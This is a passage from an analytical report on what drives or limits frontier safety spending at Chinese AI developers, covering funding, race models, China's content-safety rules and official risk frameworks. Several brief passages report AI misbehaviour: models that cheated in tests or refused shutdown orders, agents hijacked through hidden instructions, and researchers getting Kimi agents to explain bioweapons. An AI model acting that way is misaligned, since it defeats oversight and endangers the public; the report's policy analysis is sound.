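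- Z.AI sold new shares for about $4 billion around July, more than seven times what it had raised when it listed, according to Inferential Gap.
- MiniMax raised HK$16.04 billion (about $2.1 billion) in July through shares and bonds, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half as AI demand*.
- Moonshot closed a funding round that valued it at $50 billion, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least US$12 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. That is the price investors put on the whole company, and the cash it received would be much less.
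- DeepSeek was close to raising at least $12 billion in early October, by the same account, and unnamed sources later put the final sum at about $15 billion. With its first outside round, that makes about 150 billion yuan in six months, according to mainland media reports cited in The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* (2026).

Z.AI's $4 billion would cover its adjusted losses for nearly seven years at the rate of early 2026. MiniMax's new money, added to the $1.3 billion it had in June, would last more than five. Neither company is likely to keep its losses that low. MiniMax's losses more than doubled in a year, mainly because it spent more on research, an increase it attributes to the cloud services it uses for training. Chinese founders may still feel poor compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have each raised more than $100 billion,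 but a start-up with billions of dollars can afford to spend a few million on tests.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but the centre will take time to build, so money won't solve the chip shortage straight away. Until then, DeepSeek may find it easier to pay for safety staff than for a large monitoring system.

DeepSeek also helps test whether investors hold safety spending down. Most investors in its first outside funding round put their money into a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, agreed to leave it there for five years, and got no voting rights. Only China's state-backed AI fund kept its votes. The Decoder reports that Liang told investors he cared more about basic research than short-term profit. He has more freedom than most founders to pay for work that earns nothing, so if DeepSeek still does little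 on frontier safety, shareholder pressure is a poor explanation.

Z.AI expanded its safety work at about the time it raised money by selling shares. Its co-founder Tang Jie announced the ten-billion-yuan plan for research into how models work internally in July, and the staged release of GLM-5.3 followed in August. Chen thinks access to public markets helped, but she also credits growing evidence that models, including Z.AI's own, could behave dangerously. The timing doesn't show how much each contributed. The plan would take more than two years of Z.AI's entire research and development budget at the early 2026 rate, so the company can carry it out only by spreading the cost over many years, raising its research budget sharply or counting a good deal of ordinary research as safety work.

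There is little sign that Alibaba and Tencent have done better on safety than the start-ups, though they should have long ago if lack of money were the main problem. Alibaba and the start-up Z.AI got almost the same overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's July index. In May, Chen reviewed recent release documents and found no safety results. The documents she listed included some from Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu.

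In an official Chinese test in July 2025, CAICT assessed nine models from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk but kept most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so the test doesn't show whether Alibaba's models were safer.

The large groups may do more in private. They also can't buy all the chips they want, and RAND noted in 2025 that ByteDance and Baidu were complaining of shortages. But a lack of money alone can't be what stops Tencent from paying for a basic set of tests. It put 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, a thousand times the cost of the hypothetical 10-million-yuan programme.

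## Does racing rivals at home and in America push safety aside?

Racing probably puts some pressure on safety work at Chinese developers, but the argument for this is mostly theoretical. It assumes that being first is an advantage, that safety work takes time, and that each developer expects the others not to wait. If all three assumptions hold, a developer that stops to test loses customers to one that doesn't, and the public is no safer because the untested rival model comes out anyway.

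### Do the premises hold in China?

Being first does help a developer, though often not for long. In September 2026 a model called Space Bunny Alpha appeared without its maker's name on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. According to United Daily News' *不聽美企喊放慢？* (2026), its use rose quickly because it performed well, and observers thought it was a MiniMax model. Programmers who adopt a model without knowing who made it can switch to another just as easily.

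Open weights can make an early lead last longer, because programmers who have already adapted one model have less reason to start again with another. Outside programmers have built more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). But scarce chips limit what a developer gains by launching sooner. Investor.bg's *Една година след DeepSeek китайските AI компании се надпреварват* reports that Z.AI released a free version of GLM 4.7 in January 2026 and two days later had to restrict new subscriptions to its coding tool because demand had strained its computing power.

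The clearest testimony that caution delays development comes from Sam Altman, the head of the American company OpenAI. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Altman said slowing internal development had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. He had a reason to stress the disadvantage, since a slowdown looks more sincere when it hurts the company.

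People in both China and America say that the other country will not wait. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said America couldn't halt AI development without losing its edge to China. In September Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were still buying computing power and releasing models while they called for restraint. By December the heads of both companies said they had slowed down internally. If they are telling the truth, the claim that the Americans will not wait had become partly wrong.

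### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of such a race. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

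A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose developer A has a capability of 0.8, developer B has 0.5, and both know this. If A chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.1. B can beat that with a safety level just below 0.4, which gives it almost a 40 per cent chance of success. Because *e* is 1, B gains nothing from letting A win, so it cuts its safety, and A has to respond by cutting its own. They stop when A's safety reaches 0.3, because B could then win only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. A wins with a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

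If the two developers mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), A can stop cutting safety at 0.6. B would get 0.3 whether it undercut A or let A win, so it has no reason to cut further. The risk falls to 40 per cent. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a bigger lead lets it be more careful.

Teams may not know even their own capability. Each then chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), again capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following average risks of disaster when µ is 1.

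| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing how capable the teams are raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety. More teams usually raise the risk too, except when capability varies widely and each team knows only its own. In that case, a large field makes a weak and reckless winner less likely. A higher µ always lowers the risk, because cutting corners then matters less relative to skill.

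China's market fits the model in some ways. It has at least nine serious competitors, and they know a good deal about each other because anyone can download and test a rival's open-weight model. Enmity probably varies between companies, since a start-up that falls behind may fail, while Tencent would share in the success of the rivals it has invested in.

The race model's percentages are not a forecast for China. The model assumes a single finish line, but Chinese developers release one AI system after another, and a company that loses one round can win the next. It also counts only the winner's safety, although an open-weight system that comes fifth can still help someone attack a hospital. Finally, it understates the incentive to neglect safety, because its teams treat a disaster as the loss of everything they value, while a real developer would bear only part of the harm.

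### Sixteen models in a month

Ten leading Chinese AI companies released 16 new models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that United Daily News reported. The count includes image and speech models but excludes models built on another company's model. American developers were about as busy. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counts at least 10 to 12 launches or updates that month from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. That is more per company than in China, but it includes variants.

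It is less clear whether the Chinese pace is rising. BenchLM, a website that compares AI models, counted two new language models from eight major Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. The first figure looks too low, because Alibaba, Moonshot and Baidu all launched models in January. Without it, the increase is from 17 to 20. Chinese companies also released models in bursts before 2026, with at least ten major launches or updates in two weeks of March 2025, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *China inunda o mundo com modelos de IA após sucesso da DeepSeek*.

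Several of the September models were small and cheap, built for AI agents, such as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5.3-FlashX. Such models are usually less capable than a company's flagship, so 16 releases add less danger than 16 flagships would. The next flagships may be much bigger, though. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with about 2.4 trillion in its August flagship.

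A count of releases also doesn't show how long each model spent in testing. A company that tested every model for six weeks could still release one every two weeks if three teams worked in rotation.

### Chinese answers to the call to slow down

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on leading developers to improve their models more slowly. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on V4.1 rejected the idea, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by NDTV Profit. He said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

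The engineer worried about what the leaders would do with their position, which differs somewhat from the racing argument's fear that others won't wait. Someone with only that fear would agree to slow down if others did, but proof that the leaders had slowed down wouldn't settle the engineer's worry. One engineer doesn't decide DeepSeek's release dates, but his view was not unusual. Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slower pace on safety grounds, according to the Bloomberg reporting in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

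Chinese commentators mostly attacked the Americans' motives. State-owned China Daily called the proposal "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued in Global Times that tougher tests and audits would slow the leaders' competitors most, because established leaders can absorb the cost and later entrants would struggle to. That worry is reasonable for a small newcomer but weaker for Moonshot or DeepSeek, which can easily afford basic tests.

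A government can reject a slowdown and still acknowledge the danger. On the day of the China Daily editorial, an official standards body issued an updated safety framework under the CAC's guidance, in which it warned of AI systems that improve themselves and of technical change that might outpace human control. In June Premier Li Qiang had also spoken of the risk of losing control of technology, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*.

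At a Hong Kong forum in December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount." But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, Kanchwala reports. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, but also called for compulsory reporting of incidents. He pointed to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with continued innovation. Both positions allow for safety spending that doesn't require everyone to slow down, though neither man runs a frontier developer.

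### Rivals at home and rivals in America

The pressure to release models quickly probably comes mainly from other Chinese developers. On 31 July 2026, MiniMax and ByteDance launched competing video models and DeepSeek opened its updated V4 Flash to outside programmers, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max about two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Companies also use cash to compete for users. Before the 2026 Lunar New Year, Tencent said it would give away 1 billion yuan through its chatbot.

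American models are a less direct threat to these sales because they cost much more. Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) cites tests in which one complex task cost $0.03 with V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Fable 5. A customer who chose a Chinese model for its price is more likely to switch to another Chinese model than to pay 100 times as much. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, Z.AI would still face competition from DeepSeek.

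Rivalry with America probably matters more for how developers divide their chips and staff. Semafor reports that DeepSeek wants to at least double every department as it pursues artificial general intelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities), and that Z.AI plans to spend the proceeds of a mainland listing on the same goal. Such ambitions draw resources into training, though doubling every department would also double any safety team DeepSeek has.

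The racing model helps explain why the domestic race could be harder to slow than the race with America. In the model, a leader can delay for safety only as long as its lead over the nearest competitor lasts. Amodei makes a similar point about American companies, saying their lead over China limits how far they can slow down. That lead is a matter of months, whereas Moonshot had about two weeks before Alibaba released a comparable model.

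### The follower's position

A developer that trails the leader by some months can read the leader's safety reports, reuse its test methods and study its accidents, which should make safety work cheaper. But if a model at the same level has already been in use for months without a catastrophe, the developer may also conclude that its own model is harmless, which would weaken its motive to test. Both effects are plausible, and their strength depends partly on the length of the lag, but nobody appears to have measured either at a Chinese developer.

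Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026.

The gap may have narrowed since then. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That figure doesn't compare countries, but Chinese developers make many of the best open models. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 looked close to the American frontier on some general benchmarks, though Kimi K3 was well behind in the joint British and American cyber tests. A lag of four to eight months is a fair summary, though it is shorter in some skills and longer in others.

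Any estimate of how far Chinese models lag American ones is rough. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the estimate depends on whether one compares a model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a trend line. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April, which suggests a lag of seven and a half months. But V3.2's uncertainty range was 141.0 to 147.2. The lag would be less than five months at the top of that range and ten months or more at the bottom.

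Even four months is long enough to copy a published test, so a lack of known methods is a poor excuse for skipping basic checks that the leaders have published. Followers may still not run them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. China's commerce ministry says such American accusations have no factual basis. If Anthropic's accusation is true, the companies put effort into copying a leader's capabilities, and there is no sign of a similar effort to copy its safety tests.

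Four to eight months is much too short to show that a model is harmless. A model with a 10 per cent chance each year of helping someone cause a catastrophe would still go eight months without one about 93 per cent of the time. The American model also usually ran behind filters that a downloaded Chinese model lacks. Older models also cause harm. A hacker used DeepSeek and Kimi models and an old version of Claude to attack as many as 100 organisations, according to a Forbes report cited by NDTV Profit.

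As the lag shrinks, a follower has less time to learn from the leader and less reason to feel reassured. In areas where it has moved ahead, it can't rely on either. By August, for example, ByteDance's Seedance had passed every rival in video generation, so ByteDance can't rely on an American company to discover first what goes wrong with a model that good.

### How much of the race is perception?

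Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk that American fear of China comes more from psychology than from measured capability. She asked people in Washington how big a lead America would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, the claim that China won't slow down can justify racing indefinitely.

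Qian thinks people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Her examples include electricity and talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power can't replace missing chips. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

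She has good evidence that Chinese models have stayed months behind on general benchmarks, but her claim that China is nowhere close to catching up is harder to defend if the lag is now about four months. Benchmarks also can't rule out that a company has kept a better model private, a possibility the security expert Alex Stamos raises in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

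A mistaken belief can still drive a race, since a developer acts on what it thinks its rivals will do. Correcting the belief would help only if the true gap were wide. In the two-developer example, a leader that discovered its lead was 0.6 instead of 0.3 could double its safety. American companies that overestimate China might be in this position. Accurate information would help Moonshot little, because it would show that Alibaba really was two weeks behind.

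### Has racing cut safety work at a named company?

The accounts of the 2026 launches cited above don't identify any Chinese developer that cancelled or shortened a test, or moved staff off safety, to beat a rival. Semafor reports experts' warnings that competition without cooperation brings serious cybersecurity risks, but it names no company that cut safety work. A company could easily keep such a decision private, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none exists. Direct evidence might be a former employee's account of a cancelled test, or two internal schedules showing that a company shortened testing after a rival announced its launch.

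Chinese developers compete in a crowded field, release models quickly and publish few safety results, as we would expect if racing pushed safety aside. So far that is the only evidence that it does, and developers that didn't believe in extreme risks, or had no customer asking for tests, would behave the same way without any race.

Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 is evidence against the strongest version of the argument that competition pushes safety aside. Z.AI accepted a delay even though Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all recently released strong models. Competition may still help explain why Z.AI set a release date before it knew the test results.

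## What do China's binding rules make developers pay for?

China's binding rules require developers to pay for content safety before they can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. This includes filters, test questions, checks on training data and monitoring staff, nearly all of it to control what a model says. No binding rule requires developers to test whether a model could help cause extreme harm.

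### From training data to launch

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The phrase is vague, but a chatbot that anyone can ask about politics almost certainly qualifies. Selling access through a programming interface also counts as providing a service.

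Most of the detail on how to pass the assessment, which the Interim Measures don't explain, is in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, so it doesn't bind companies by itself. But its drafters meant it to support filing, and a developer that ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator some other way. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax among the organisations that drafted the standard.

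The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting separatism or spreading harmful falsehoods, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation or loss of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

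A developer training a model for a public chatbot has to check a sample of a website's material before collecting data from it, and can't use the site if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. After collection, it has to check another sample and filter everything that remains. The people who label examples for safety training have to pass an assessment first, and a second person has to approve every safety example. The developer also has to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

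Then it tests the model. The table shows the main requirements.

| What the developer prepares | Minimum size | Updates | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of keywords | 10,000 | Weekly | None |
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | At most 5% refused |

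Only the 90 per cent pass rate is in the body of the standard. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods, so developers probably have some room to depart from them. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

Reviewers judge the answers to at least 1,000 of the 2,000 risk questions by hand, and software judges at least 1,000 more. People also check the answers to at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal sets. At two minutes per answer, one person would need about 53 hours, or seven working days, to review the minimum of 1,600 answers. A model that gives acceptable answers 90 per cent of the time would pass the 1,000-question test only about half the time, but one at 92 per cent would pass about 99 times in 100. A developer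 therefore needs only a small margin above 90 per cent to be nearly sure of passing.

The continuing work probably costs much more than a single round of tests. After launch, the developer has to screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal material, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. It also has to handle complaints and reassess the model after every important update, which may be often because developers in this market release models so quickly. The Interim Measures also make a provider responsible for its model's output as if it were the publisher. A provider that finds illegal content must stop the model from producing it, retrain the model and report to the authorities.

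A model that misses one of the required test results fails that part of the assessment, so the developer has to fix the model and test it again. If a provider breaks the rules after launch, regulators can apply penalties from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

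In the first section's invented example, each day of delay cost the developer 1.5 million yuan. At that rate, a 30-day suspension would cost 45 million yuan, so a developer has good reason to pay for a few reviewers and a filter.

### Where the duties stop

The Interim Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and let its own engineers use it for months without a filing. This gap matters for loss of control because a model could cause damage inside the company before anyone decides to launch it. The measures also don't cover services offered only abroad, and MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside mainland China.

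A newer rule does reach research inside companies. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued final measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The committees must review projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. CAICT and another state institute plan to write standards for these reviews. If the standards address dangerous capabilities, the committees could cover work that the Interim Measures exempt. Otherwise, a committee could approve a project after looking only at privacy and bias.

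The Interim Measures don't mention open-weight models. But according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts wrote in the journal *Science* that China's rules exempt research and open-source releases. The group included people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, who have an interest in that reading, and the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws. Their reading fits the text, because the duties fall on whoever provides a service. A Chinese company that hosts a downloaded model for the public would need its own filing, but the developer would not need one just for publishing the weights.

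A developer that publishes weights often runs a public chatbot on the same model and has to test that service anyway. But the tests don't check whether a downloaded copy stays safe after somebody tampers with it.

The standard does require providers to include a security module with copies of a model that run on phones and other devices. The module checks output against a keyword list, keeps logs and downloads updates when the device goes online. So regulators have found a way to attach safeguards to a model outside its developer's servers, but it works only while the provider controls the software on the device. Somebody who downloads the weights alone can leave the module out.

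Even for a public service, the tests barely measure dangerous capabilities. The 31 risks include promoting terrorism and a catch-all for other illegal content, but help with weapons or cyber attacks isn't listed by name. The pass rates are also averages across all the risks. If a question bank had the minimum number of terrorism questions, a sample of 1,000 would include about 25. A model could fail them all and still pass with 97.5 per cent if it answered everything else correctly. It could also fail all of the roughly 12 terrorism questions in the 300-question refusal test and still pass, because the test allows 15 wrong answers.

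An average makes sense for most content, since one rude or biased answer does limited harm. But one useful answer about making a biological weapon could be enough for an attacker.

The tests also use single questions, so a developer could score well without noticing that its model, like GLM-5.2, never refuses to build attacks in longer tasks. Mint reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. The researchers may have used a version that never went through a Chinese filing, such as a downloaded copy.

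### The texts that name extreme risks

Chinese officials do write about extreme risks, but mostly in documents that don't oblige developers to do anything.

| Text | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025 and 2026) | Many risks, including weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control | Recommendations |
| Emergency-response guide (September 2025) | Content, data and cyber incidents | Guidance |
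| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (October 2025) | AI research, ethics and risk monitoring | A law, but the article describes what the state will do |
| Guidelines on AI agents (2026) | Safety and controllability of agents | Guidelines |
| Rules on human-like services (in force July 2026) | Emotional harm and protection of minors | Binding |

TC260 published the first version of the framework in September 2024. It already covered the possibility that AI could become autonomous and try to seize control from humans, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted.

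The second version went further, warning that extremists might get knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. Some of the framework's remedies are concrete, such as keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and giving humans a way to shut systems down in an emergency. For open models, it suggests only that developers should better assess how flaws spread from one model to others.

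Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework followed on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It discusses models that cheated in tests or refused orders to shut down, and it gives AI agents and robots their own risk categories, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026). Under the framework, an agent should have its own identity, only the permissions it needs, and human approval for high-risk actions.

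The new version also adds five grades of risk and controlled trials known as sandboxes, with conditions under which companies would escape liability. How sandboxes affect safety spending would depend on those conditions. If a company escaped liability only after testing its model thoroughly, it would have a reason to test. If the conditions were loose, it would bear less of the loss from an accident and have less reason to prevent one.

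Recommendations like these can quickly turn into standards. Within four months of the framework's first version, TC260 published a draft list of standards to implement it. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer therefore treat the framework as a preview of future rules.

But TC260 doesn't turn every warning into a standard. AI Safety in China reports that its priorities for 2026 included agents, human-like services, data security and AI guardrails. None was specifically about biological weapons or loss of control. TC260 did set up a dedicated AI safety working group in March, and its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for the group to anticipate frontier risks.

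The emergency-response guide is more practical. It recommends that AI service providers set up response teams, run drills, monitor inputs and outputs in real time and report significant incidents. The highest of its four severity levels includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. The guide gives the sharing of hacking techniques as an example of harmful content but doesn't mention loss of control. It recommends drills like the one Z.AI reported to the Future of Life Institute, though Z.AI may have had other reasons for holding it.

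The amended Cybersecurity Law has more legal weight than any of these guides, but its new AI article is less demanding of developers. It creates no new duties for companies, and instead commits the state to supporting research and computing power, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring.

The binding rules on human-like services cover AI that offers continuous emotional interaction. They ban virtual partners for minors and require providers to intervene when a user is at high risk, for example of suicide. A developer of AI companions may have to spend a good deal on these protections, but they don't address catastrophic misuse.

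How senior officials rank AI risks also helps explain the gap. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks in a 2026 article and put threats to political security first, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」*. AI-driven cyber attacks came second, and his examples were American models. AI Safety in China noted that an earlier CAICT report gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it would be very severe but seemed unlikely soon. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring. President Xi Jinping has since called for measures to forestall loss of control, in a 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

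### How fast the authorities moved on OpenClaw

Some of the researchers Chen spoke to trusted the government to step in if models became dangerous. Its response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, gives some support to that view. The agent spread rapidly in China in early 2026, and AI Safety in China traced what the authorities did:

- On 5 February, the industry ministry's database of software flaws warned of security risks in some versions.
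- In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of hijacking through hidden instructions, malicious plug-ins and misread commands.
- A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "safe lobster farming manual" for users. The title alone drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote.
- By April, TC260 had drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing the agent safely, and an industry alliance was collecting good practice from cloud companies and testing their security.

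TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents in general, which identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. It focused mainly on immediate problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but also included ways to limit an agent's autonomy.

The authorities issued a second warning about six weeks after the first, and a draft guide after about two months. That is fast for a government, but they were mostly giving advice, and the danger was already visible to users. Users could also change OpenClaw's settings to make it safer after installing it, or remove it. If a new open-weight model could help someone build a biological weapon, people around the world could download it within days, and a warning six weeks later would come too late.

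The speed of the official response could even weaken developers' motive to test in advance, because a developer that expects the state to notice danger early has less reason to pay for its own tests. But the OpenClaw case is no evidence that the state would notice a dangerous capability before release. The first official warning was about software flaws, and the product was already in use.

### How strictly do regulators enforce the rules?

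The filing requirement is probably the easiest to enforce, because a company must deal with the regulator to offer a public service lawfully. Enforcement of later duties is likely to be less even, because it depends on inspections, complaints and officials' attention.

Some duties are hard to enforce because they are vague. Singer and Sheehan cite a 2022 rule for recommendation algorithms that told platforms to "actively transmit positive energy". The same rule had a clearer effect on product design, since platforms added an option to turn recommendations off. GB/T 45654-2025 is much more precise, but CSET questions how far regulators can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

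Enforcement against technology companies has also come in waves. Between 2020 and 2022, the authorities halted Ant Group's stock market listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. They became more accommodating after ChatGPT appeared and the economy weakened. Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. Alibaba's fine was for monopolistic practices, so it is evidence that the state will fine a developer heavily, but not that it will do so over an unsafe model.

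Waves of enforcement make it hard for a developer to decide how much to spend. In the invented example, a 30-day suspension costs 45 million yuan. If the chance of one is 2 per cent a year, it is worth spending up to 900,000 yuan to avoid it. In a crackdown, the chance might rise to 50 per cent, and it would be worth spending up to 22.5 million. A developer that expects crackdowns to come and go would probably prefer safeguards it can add quickly and show to an inspector, such as a bigger keyword list, over research that takes years.

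Companies can also get expensive duties softened before a rule takes effect. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required developers to ensure that all training data and output were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars publicly objected, and Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied against it. The final version mostly required developers to take effective measures to improve quality.

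The rules on human-like services went through a similar change. The draft required a person to take over a conversation in high-risk situations, while the final version requires only necessary intervention. But the authorities strengthened the protections for children, so lobbying doesn't remove every cost when officials care enough about the harm. A proposal to require dangerous-capability tests would probably face similar lobbying.

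### Does content work replace frontier safety or prepare for it?

Content rules could divert resources from frontier safety. A developer has a limited number of people who know how to make models safer, and the rules give them work with weekly and monthly deadlines. If Z.AI's safety team really has only about ten people, updating question banks could take up a good share of their time. Managers may also feel that they have done enough on safety once a filing succeeds.

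The argument is less convincing when applied to money. A round of content tests is cheap, and a developer that no longer had to pay for filters and labelling wouldn't necessarily spend the savings on testing for biological risks, because removing the content rules would give it no new reason to do so.

xAI and Mistral, which are based outside China, got lower grades from the Future of Life Institute than Z.AI and Alibaba. This suggests that Chinese content rules are not the main thing crowding out frontier safety, but it is only weak evidence because the companies differ in many other ways.

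Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about the content rules. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they argue that regulators could extend assessment before launch, continuous monitoring and incident response to catastrophic risks, although current measures mainly target content and ordinary security problems. They also think the numerical pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 show that regulators are willing to set standards based on capabilities.

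The pass marks measure a model's answers, not its capabilities. To measure capabilities, testers may have to remove the model's refusals, connect it to tools and let it work for hours. A developer could meet every pass mark without having anyone who knows how to run such a test.

Several other parts would be easier to extend:

- **The filing:** regulators already have a point at which they can require evidence before a public launch, so they could add a new test without creating a new permission.
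- **User monitoring:** a provider that discovers illegal use already has to act against the user, keep records and report it. The same staff and systems could look for people planning cyber attacks.
- **Data filtering:** developers already screen their training data for banned material, and could also remove detailed weapons knowledge, as the framework suggests. This would help with open-weight models, because a downloaded copy would lack that knowledge too, though somebody could try to train it back in.

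Work on content compliance may have helped a little with other kinds of safety, since GLM-5.2 often refused openly malicious requests. But all three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index failed on risk assessment, nearly three years after the Interim Measures took effect. If content work led developers to test for dangerous capabilities on its own, more of those tests should have been visible by then.

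The existing staff would also need help. A content reviewer can recognise a banned slogan or an insult, but judging whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work takes a biologist. GB/T 45654-2025 requires developers to train the people who label data and to have monitoring staff who keep up with national policy, but it doesn't require them to hire a biologist.

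## What has already led a Chinese developer to do more?

Two Chinese start-ups visibly did more about frontier safety in the second half of 2026, though no rule required it. Z.AI announced a large research plan in July, then held back the weights of a new model in August because of cyber risk. Moonshot began a safety review after outside researchers got alarming answers from its Kimi agents. Z.AI's case is better documented. It is also more interesting because the company acted before its new model had caused any known harm.

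### Tang Jie's letter and the share sale

Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie sent staff a letter on 11 July 2026 announcing a strategy called "Touch High", which put research towards artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term sales. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* lists its four priorities: long and complex tasks, agents that work without supervision, models that train themselves, and safety governance. The first three would make Z.AI's models more capable and probably harder to oversee.

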